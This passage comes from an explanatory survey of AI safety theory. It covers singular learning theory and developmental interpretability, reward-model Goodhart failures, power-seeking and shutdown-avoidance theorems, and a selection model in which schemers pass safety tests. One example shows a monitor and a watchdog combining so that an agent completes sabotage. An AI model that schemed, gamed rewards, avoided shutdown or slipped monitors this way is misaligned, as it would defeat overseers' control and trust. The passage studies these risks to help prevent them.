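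Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and answer questions it couldn't answer by sampling. He thinks the next few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has roughly zero chance of working, but that a useful technique could well emerge along the way. Christiano made his estimates while recruiting for ARC, and Matolcsi made his after leaving it.

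A developer who needs safeguards next year can't rely on ARC's plan, because several of its parts would have to succeed first. ARC's programme may take as long as agent foundations, but ARC could find out sooner if it is failing. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, by some time in 2027. Matching sampling on the 432-parameter network, and on others trained the same way, would be a good sign. A much harder test is the network that scores positions in the chess program Stockfish. Christiano guesses that explaining it would be about halfway to explaining a large language model.

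## Developmental interpretability: how training builds structure

ARC's plan starts with watching a model train and detecting each new piece of structure in its weights. Developmental interpretability is a separate research programme focused on that step. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism partly through the stages of its embryo's growth. Timaeus started the programme, and its researchers now continue it at Resolution.

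Developmental interpretability relies on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that bears on an old question about subsystem alignment. Many possible networks fit the training data equally well, and some of them would behave badly on other data. Singular learning theory predicts which ones an idealised learner would end up with.

### Why counting parameters fails

Statisticians ordinarily warn against models with more adjustable parameters than data points, because such models can fit noise as easily as a real pattern. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites work in which large networks reached zero training error on labels that were pure noise. Yet networks trained on real data usually predict new cases well, and the number of parameters can't explain the difference.

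The standard formulas also assume that exactly one setting of the parameters is best, and that the loss rises in every direction around it, as in a bowl. Statisticians call such a model regular. With d parameters and n data points, a regular model has a complexity penalty of about (d/2) log n, where log is the natural logarithm, so each parameter adds the same amount to the penalty.

Networks break these assumptions. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other is. The best settings form a cross instead of a point, and moving along either arm doesn't change the output. The same thing happens inside large networks. If later layers don't use a neuron's output, the weights that feed into that neuron can take any value.

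### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory measures this freedom by the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares this to how the volume of water in a basin changes as the water level falls. Equivalently, raising the tolerance by a factor of c multiplies the volume by c^λ (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024).

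For example, if the loss is a² + b², the settings within ε of the best fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the coefficient is 1, which is the regular value d/2 for two parameters. The tiny network above instead has a loss proportional to a²b². If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings where a²b² is at most ε cover an area of 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)). The logarithm changes slowly, so the coefficient is 1/2.

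If we cut the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the disc shrinks a hundredfold, from an area of 0.000314 to 0.00000314, while the region around the cross shrinks only sevenfold, from 0.224 to 0.032. Both models have two parameters, but good settings cover a far larger area in the second.

A direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The coefficient therefore works as a count of the directions that the data constrain. Researchers mostly use a local version, which depends only on the loss near the solution that training reached. Its value stays the same under a smooth change of parameters, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, so in theory it is a property of the solution and not of the parameters chosen to describe it.

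### A trade between accuracy and complexity

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts the belief as data arrive. Free energy is a score for a region of settings, and the learner puts more belief on regions with lower scores. For the region around a solution with average loss L and coefficient λ, the formula is

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

The first term is the loss from fitting n data points imperfectly. The second comes from the volume. With n data points, the learner can't reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved the full formula, which has some smaller terms.

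The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only as log n, so the learner favours simple solutions when it has little data and accurate ones when it has more. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 50.

| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 246 | 561 | A |
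| 48,600 | 1,026 | 1,026 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 2,058 | 1,576 | B |

The two scores are equal when n / log n is (50 − 5) / (0.02 − 0.01), or 4,500, which happens at roughly 48,600 data points. The switch is abrupt because belief depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for A at about 47,800 data points and 1,000 to 1 for B at about 49,300. Between those points, the learner shifts its belief from A to B without finding a blend of the two.

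If training works in a similar way, it should proceed in stages. A network would keep one kind of solution for a long time, then quickly replace it with a more accurate and more complex one. The loss would fall in steps while the coefficient rose in steps.

This picture also gives a reason training might settle on the wrong goal. In the maze where every training door is red, "reach the door" and "reach something red" have equal loss, so only their coefficients differ. Training favors the simpler goal, and more data of the same kind strengthens that tendency. If a few doors are blue, the intended goal has a lower loss and training eventually favors it, but perhaps only after far more data than the engineers have.

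### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for small models with tools from algebraic geometry. For larger networks, researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights and run something close to gradient descent, but add random noise at each step and a pull back towards the starting point. The weights then wander around the solution. Where there is plenty of room, they can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

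λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

With 100,000 data points, n / log n is about 8,690, so an average rise of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 87. For a loss of w² with a single weight, the average rise is (log n) / (2n), and multiplying by n / log n gives 1/2, which is the correct coefficient.

The researcher has to choose the level of noise, the size of the steps and the strength of the pull. If the pull is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull, and if it is too weak, the weights leave the neighbourhood. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which measures a related quantity, runs several independent samplers and uses the spread between them as the margin of error. The spread reflects random noise but not a bias that every sampler shares. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a better check, a benchmark of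 networks whose true coefficient theorists can compute. No such check exists for large language models, because nobody knows their true coefficients.

### Stages in small networks

In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues looked for these stages in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They studied in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing its weights. Their work and a later study by Carroll and colleagues covered transformers trained on ordinary text and on artificial problems that require inferring a linear rule from examples in the prompt. In both settings they found transitions at which the estimated coefficient rose.

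In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They proved a free energy formula for this case, assuming that no run can earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same start.

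Elliott and colleagues then trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 121 open squares. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random square. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

Training typically went through three stages. At first, the mouse ignored the cheese and moved up or left with equal probability. Later, it headed for the corner but took a route through the cheese if one was available. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimated coefficient was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. A regular model with those coefficients would have about 57, 252 and 657 parameters. Regret dropped sharply at each transition as the estimated coefficient jumped.

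The estimate also drifted down late in the third stage, although the mouse's behaviour had stopped changing. The theory allows for this, since many settings give the same behaviour and training should favour those with more nearby settings that perform about as well.

The result is good evidence that the predicted pattern can occur in reinforcement learning, but it can't show how common the pattern is. For the 25 runs, Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that produced two transitions most often. When they discounted later rewards less, the agent sometimes skipped the middle stage.

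Stopping training in the second stage would produce a mouse that seeks the corner, the grid's version of seeking red things. Elliott and colleagues argue that an early policy can be a different algorithm from the final one, rather than the less refined version that is usually assumed, and that the better algorithm may not appear until the agent has had much more experience. They suggest that gathering resources or control could be a simple strategy of this kind. It helps in many environments, so an agent might learn it instead of a long list of behaviours tailored to each.

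### Billion-parameter models

In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its core techniques to models with billions of parameters, which had removed its main concerns about whether they were practical. But being able to run a sampler on a large model doesn't show that the sampler's output means anything.

One way to check the estimate is to compare it with something else that should depend on complexity. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared it with how far a model can be compressed. Storing each weight with fewer digits changes it slightly, which does little harm if many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. They proved that a model's learning coefficient determines the leading term in the number of bits needed to describe it in a certain code. They then compressed open language models from the Pythia family,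 with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, and when the weights were rounded, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates measure something real about large models, at least for the model as a whole.

Developmental interpretability needs more than that, because it aims to find particular structures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who work at the University of California, Los Angeles, outside the groups that developed the method, tested this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used Pythia-1B, which has 154 checkpoints saved during training. The model's task was to close nested brackets in the right order.

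They first identified the components of the model that do the task, without using singular learning theory. They disabled components one at a time and in groups, measured what went wrong, and narrowed the model's 144 components to 26. Removing the information that some of these carry about which brackets are still open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information left it at about 60%.

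At the end of training, disabling components with higher estimated coefficients also tended to do more damage. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues hadn't located the relevant components for that task.

The results across training are harder to interpret. A component's importance and the curvature of the loss around its weights tended to rise and fall together, with a median correlation of 0.51. But Ji and colleagues got 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical importance of all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model, so it is little evidence about any one component.

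A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count tracked importance fairly well for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component mostly grows by getting stronger along directions the data already constrain, so the count stays the same. A developer who watched only for a rising coefficient could therefore miss a capability that was strengthening.

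They also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's usual size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the leading correction was about 0.03%. The count also kept growing as they made the sampler more sensitive to small rises in loss, because the directions don't divide neatly into constrained and free.

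Near its trained weights, Pythia-1B's loss landscape looked more like a bowl with many nearly flat directions than like the cross in the tiny network. The standard sampler's estimate still tracked when the model learned how far back the last open bracket was, while none of the local measures did. But if that signal comes from samples that have left the neighbourhood of the trained weights, the estimate isn't measuring the local learning coefficient, and the theorems don't explain it. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task, so other models may look different.

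### Changing the data to change the model

The same sampling can suggest how to change what a model learns. Suppose that, among the networks the sampler visits, those that do better on one training example do worse on some test. Giving that example more weight in training should then make the model worse on the test. Researchers call the size of this effect a susceptibility and calculate it from the covariance between the two losses. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet invert the calculation, starting from a desired change in behaviour and working out how much weight each training example should have to produce it.

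In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. On a set of hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, the original model chose the better answer 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

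Wang and colleagues computed the susceptibility of 74,508 training pairs, reweighted them and trained the model again. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so for those pairs they swapped which answer counted as better. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy ones, where style points to the right answer, fell by 14 points, and the overall score hardly changed.

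The one bad side effect was that accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for questions that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, partly because the better answer was much longer. Restoring their normal weight undid about two thirds of the damage without losing the improvement on hard comparisons. Being able to find a cause like this in the data and then confirm it by retraining is probably the most useful part of the result.

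The weights also worked for other models in the same family, adding 16 points on hard comparisons for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one. They added only 2.8 for a Llama model, which is from a different family. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting signals inside the network and needs no training, had gained up to 13.2 points on another reward model.

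It is less clear how much the theory contributed. It covers small changes to the weights, and these were large. Wang and colleagues say they found empirically that the calculated direction remained useful at that size, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. They add that the relationship between their samples and the distribution they are meant to come from is not well understood theoretically. They also used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success, and consulted their second benchmark when choosing settings.

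### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

The free energy formula describes a learner that considers all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent holds one setting at a time and moves it a short way downhill. In the earlier example, a Bayesian learner with 100,000 data points assigns much higher probability to B than to A. A network that has settled at A may never reach B if every path there first goes uphill. The number of data points in the formula also differs from the number of training steps.

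Researchers use "phase transition" for sudden changes in both Bayesian learning and neural network training. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement complained that people often mean only that the loss curve is S-shaped. A claim about what changed inside the network needs further evidence. In a reply elsewhere, Murfet distinguishes between the Bayesian and training senses of the term. A Bayesian transition is a sudden shift of belief from one region of parameter space to another, like a phase transition in physics, while a transition in training is a change in the path of one network. He concedes that the link between them isn't obvious, but argues that there is one because the same critical points, where the loss is level in every direction, dominate both.

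That is a good reason to expect some resemblance, but it isn't enough to predict which Bayesian transitions will show up in training. Elliott and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis. They derive predictions from the Bayesian theory, test them on gradient descent, and leave the exact relationship as an open problem. The mouse experiment supports the hypothesis in one small environment.

Levine suggests starting with linear networks, because theorists can already solve their training exactly in some cases. These networks learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, and their error can fall in clear steps. Theorists could check whether the local coefficient rises at each step. But the networks pause at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The coefficient is undefined there, because the volume of settings that do at least as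 well doesn't shrink to zero, so theorists would first have to find the right replacement.

### When to intervene and what to aim for

Even an imperfect link could help evaluators use jumps in the coefficient to choose the few checkpoints that need time-consuming inspection. This would be most useful for sudden changes, since gradual ones give evaluators time to notice them and guess where the model is heading. However, the bracket experiment suggests that some important changes wouldn't cause a jump.

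We can know when something changed without knowing whether the change is good. A learner that prefers low coefficients will choose a simple shortcut over a complicated honest solution if both fit the data. No one has shown that solutions that are simple in this sense are also easy for people to understand. Levine poses this as an open problem for small networks that add numbers on a clock face, where researchers have already worked out one method that trained networks use. The first interesting case is a network of nine neurons and a clock with five positions, and even there no one knows whether the simplest solutions must use that method.

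Resolution's founders accept a version of this limit. They write that singular learning theory might show when to intervene to influence a model most ("the knobs"), but not how the model should behave (the settings). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, a group of methods, such as debate, that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The reward model shows why the right settings are hard to choose even when they have their intended effect. Wang and colleagues succeeded in making the model rely less on style, but it also became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal. A more detailed target, with 15 measurements instead of three, nearly removed the problem with refusals, but the gain on hard comparisons fell to 10.2 points and the loss on the second benchmark grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. They could make these corrections because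 benchmarks existed for both style and refusals. A similar benchmark for deceptive alignment would be much harder to build, since a deceptively aligned model would try to do well on it.

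## Separate threat models or one theory of agency

When no benchmark exists for a failure, theorists can try to work out in advance how it would happen. A formal threat model is a mathematical description of one way an AI system could cause harm and the assumptions under which it would do so. Theorists can write one without settling what an agent is, which helps when time is short. But developers need protection from every serious failure, including those nobody has modelled, and a collection of separate models may not provide it.

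### What a threat model contains

A formal threat model has to specify the system, its training process, the harmful event, and the assumptions that connect the training to the event. Scenarios usually omit these assumptions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts such arguments, asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a superintelligent system, because a deceptively aligned one would give the same answer. But Russell's scenario is also inconclusive, since it doesn't explain why a system that understands the request would carry it out so literally.

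A general theory of agents should describe how they reason and choose in harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A threat model can leave out nearly all of this. One of the clearest examples is a threat model about chatbots that involves no claims about goals or beliefs.

### A penalty that fails when errors have heavy tails

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers and train a chatbot to score well on it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalise the chatbot for straying far from its base model, hoping to keep it where the scores are reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the penalty achieves this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

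Their threat model has these parts:

- The system is a language model that writes an answer piece by piece and receives one score for the finished text.
- Training looks for the model with the highest value of E[U] − βD, where E[U] is the average score, D is the divergence from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.
- The harmful event is that the average score becomes extremely high while the answers are no better than the base model's.
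- The main assumption is that U = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Among the base model's answers, V has a light tail and X has a heavy one.

A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model give to answer x. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

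Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−2 for every t from 1 upwards, which is a Pareto distribution with an average of 2. The base model then gives an answer with an error above one million once in 10^12 tries. Now alter the model so that it picks such answers with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats

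This is a tiny departure from the base model. But errors above one million average two million in this distribution, so the average score rises by about 2,000. If true quality runs from 0 to 1, its average moves by at most 0.001, because only one answer in a thousand has changed.

A model can get the same rise for even less divergence by picking larger errors more rarely.

| Errors picked | New probability | Divergence in nats | Rise in average score |
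|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.52 | About 2,000 |
| Above 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0197 | About 2,000 |
| Above 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.000027 | About 2,000 |

The general proof follows the same pattern. If the model produces errors above t with probability c/t, the average error rises by at least c in the limit, because each of those errors is larger than t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the base model's chance of an error above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

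Suppose instead that errors are exponential, so the error exceeds t with probability e^−t. Picking errors above one million with probability 0.001 then requires a divergence of about 1,000 nats. Stretching the whole distribution slightly raises the average with the smallest divergence, and reaching an average of m this way requires m − 1 − log m nats. The 0.0197 nats from the Pareto example raise the average by only 0.21, and 0.03 nats raise it by 0.27. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed error, the possible gain has a limit that shrinks to zero along with the divergence. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

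*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which optimising the proxy stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless (the paper's weak form of Goodhart's law) and then harmful (the strong form).

### From the theorem to real training

The theorem proves that a bad model exists close to the base model, but not that training would find it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model tries, and the model would rarely try an answer with a probability of 10^−12. Kwa and colleagues think divergence is more likely to grow along with the score, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence. Under a cap, a model that improves its answers has less divergence left for exploiting errors, which would raise its score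 far more.

They also tested the main assumption on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Using the best of these texts 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. So the failure probably didn't threaten these reward models, though no search could cover the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and later reward models may have different errors.

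Light tails don't make a reward model safe, because the reassuring theorem also assumes that error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Very high scores come almost entirely from these answers, so selecting for high scores can't raise quality past the middling range. Some dependence between error and quality may explain why quality fell in earlier experiments as training raised scores.

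Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the score. This works well when the score is a rough stand-in for quality, but it can cause a new error when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A 2026 successor, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the KL divergence penalty with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log Σ P(x)²/Q(x). In the Pareto example, it is 13.8 nats for every row of the table, so picking rarer errors no longer reduces the penalty for the exploit.

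Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the reward gain when the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. A Pareto tail falls more slowly, so their theorem doesn't cover the example, although Hölder's inequality gives a limit for this particular tail if the order is above 2. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the proxy score closer to the intended reward than the KL penalty did.

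### When an imperfect objective becomes catastrophic

Answers no better than a base model's would be disappointing but hardly catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a threat model for much worse outcomes. It defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. One is the value achieved by an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the value achieved by an extremely capable agent maximising an arbitrary objective, such as a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants.

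Marklund and colleagues model a designer who gives an agent an approximate objective. The agent then picks the policy that best achieves this objective in the real environment. They measure, in bits, how much the objective reveals about what the designer wants. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of this information. Because the danger comes from competence, a less capable agent would be safe, and the right level of capability would produce valuable results.

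The results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent pursues the objective it receives, that it finds the best possible policy for it, and that the objective depends only on outcomes. The last assumption excludes a penalty for straying from a base model, because that penalty depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But a trained network needn't pursue the objective used to train it, as the maze with red doors showed.

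### Counting the goals that favour avoiding shutdown

The power-seeking theorems treat the agent's goal as unknown and describe which actions would be optimal for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states, each with its own reward. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places, either of which it can stay in forever. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. A patient agent goes to the state with reward 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With n places to stay, it avoids shutdown in a fraction n/(n + 1) of the assignments. In these theorems, "most" goals means at least half of the rearrangements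 that favour one side or the other, whatever reward values one starts with.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average if its rewards were random. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. States with more options tend to have more power, and optimal policies tend to keep options open.

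A common objection to studying optimal policies is that they reveal little about trained models, because an optimal policy for any realistic environment would require impossible amounts of knowledge and computation. Turner at first resisted this objection but later accepted it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality and found that power-seeking tendencies also appear in many imperfect ways of making decisions. The decision-maker only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect what it does.

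In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) added training to the analysis. They assume that the agent ends up with a random goal from among those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of new states, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any state that the agent can keep revisiting produces another goal that fits the training data. If there are nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that fit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

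This result also assumes a patient agent, rewards that are never negative, and a finite number of states and actions. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept. Singular learning theory predicts that training is more likely to find some solutions than others that fit equally well, and a goal with an unrelated reward for each unseen state is about as complicated as a goal can be.

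Thorstad objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one it does something pointless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two places, Dreamland contains the highest reward in 98% of the rearrangements. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, so developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard the 98 states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

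This is a strong objection to treating the counts as probabilities, and it applies equally to Krakovna and Kramar's result. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some arrangements are more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards. The objection doesn't refute the simpler point that a system achieves little while switched off. But Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

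*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two. It sees some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but finds that this claim often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people worry about most. The paper leaves open whether such agents would be catastrophic.

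### Which motives training selects

A random choice among goals ignores how training works. Mallen and Shlegeris try to account for training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a trained model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will survive, they diagram what the model's actions cause and trace how much each pattern would contribute to its own influence after training.

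Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Several quite different motives could earn the full reward:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer is deceptively aligned: it earns reward so that it can pursue a long-term goal after training.
- A patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, can also add up to the best training behaviour.

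If the reward is flawed, the motives that developers intend earn slightly less of it. An honest model that refuses to exploit a faulty test, for example, earns less reward than one that exploits it. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect training to favour unintended motives to some extent, but don't expect it to push behaviour all the way to the optimum. Other influences conflict: the large number of possible long-term goals favours schemers, but skipping the reasoning about such goals saves computation, which favours the other two. Much of the behaviour learned from imitating text may also survive training.

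The diagram has no numbers, so it can't give a probability that a model is a schemer. It is less formal than the Goodhart model, but its assumptions are clear enough to argue about. It is most useful for predicting how models will respond to a test in which developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would take the offer and reveal itself, but a schemer would decline because it wants to be deployed.

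Retraining until a model passes such a test can raise the chance of releasing a schemer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each training run produces a well-motivated model with probability 10%, a reward-seeker with probability 89%, and a schemer with probability 1%. The test catches every reward-seeker but passes every other model, including schemers. A developer who trains once and releases the model only if it passes has a 1% chance of releasing a schemer. If the developer instead keeps training new models until one passes, the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but each additional training run is another chance to produce a schemer that passes.

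In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen concedes that the original leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could be the main influence. AI systems may also acquire motives from one another, much as people do through culture, and these motives may keep changing after release. The diagram describes selection during development, so its predictions may no longer hold once models have good long-term memory and more control over their own learning.

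### Using the models separately

Each of these threat models can be useful even if all the others are wrong. Dreamland is a problem for the power-seeking theorems, but it doesn't affect heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues needed only about 13 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to test their reward models. A developer who found a heavy tail could limit the scores or change the penalty the same week, without deciding what counts as an agent. A failed test would also show which assumption to give up.

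But a developer can't tell from a list of threat models whether the list is complete. Suppose a developer has reduced each of five known failures to a probability of at most 0.1%. The chance that at least one occurs is then at most the sum, 0.5%, even if the failures are related. If an unlisted failure has a 5% chance, the developer has addressed only a small part of the risk. Mallen's follow-up shows that an omission can be large, since reflection was missing from a model that many people had read and discussed.

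The assumptions can also conflict. Marklund and colleagues assume that an agent pursues the objective it receives. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it picks a goal at random from those that fit its training, while Mallen and Shlegeris expect some of these goals to be much more likely than others. Such conflicts matter little when theorists are issuing warnings, because each result can apply to a different kind of system, but they matter much more when a developer wants reassurance. The 0.5% in the example is meaningful only if the assumptions behind all five estimates hold for the same system at the same time.

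Even compatible safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, an AI agent might run part of an electricity grid. One team fears that the agent will commit sabotage, which would take three steps of a minute each. The team adds a monitor that recognises each step as soon as it is complete and pauses the agent. With only the monitor installed, the agent never gets past the first step. Another team fears that the agent will freeze and leave the grid unattended. That team adds a watchdog, a program that restarts the agent where it left off after ten idle minutes. With only the watchdog, a frozen agent is soon back at work. With both, the watchdog restarts the agent after each pause, so the agent can complete the sabotage.

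With both installed, the agent completes its first step after one minute, and the monitor pauses it. The watchdog restarts it at minute 11, and it completes the second step at minute 12. The monitor pauses it again, the watchdog restarts it at minute 22, and it finishes the sabotage at minute 23. The grid fails, which both teams were trying to prevent.

Each team could have proved that its own safeguard worked. The monitor's proof would have assumed that a paused agent stays paused until a person intervenes, but the watchdog made that assumption false. Anyone who modelled the two safeguards together would have noticed the conflict. That requires a shared description of the system with every assumption written down, which a safety case might provide, but not a theory of agency. A developer with only a few years would probably do better to build that description than to wait for the theory.

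Checking whether safeguards work safely together becomes harder as they accumulate. Ten safeguards form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many to examine one by one. Theorists would need general results about which kinds of safeguards combine safely. If a system looks for ways around its safeguards, those results might well depend on how such systems reason.

### What a unified theory might add

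A unified theory is attractive mainly because theorists could use a good one to derive ways agents might fail, instead of waiting for someone to think of each failure. They reached the shutdown problem in roughly this way, by reasoning about what an agent with almost any goal would have reason to do. A unified theory could also give the separate threat models a common vocabulary. At present, "goal" can mean a reward for every state, a preference over outcomes, or a motive that is active only in certain contexts, so a result about one kind of goal doesn't automatically apply to another.

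One candidate for a first piece is the natural latent, a mathematical version of Wentworth and Lorell's idea that some ways of summarising the world suit the world itself. For example, if a loaded die with an unknown bias is rolled in two batches of a million rolls each, the bias is very nearly a natural latent for the two batches. This is because someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other, and anyone can work out the bias almost exactly from either batch alone.

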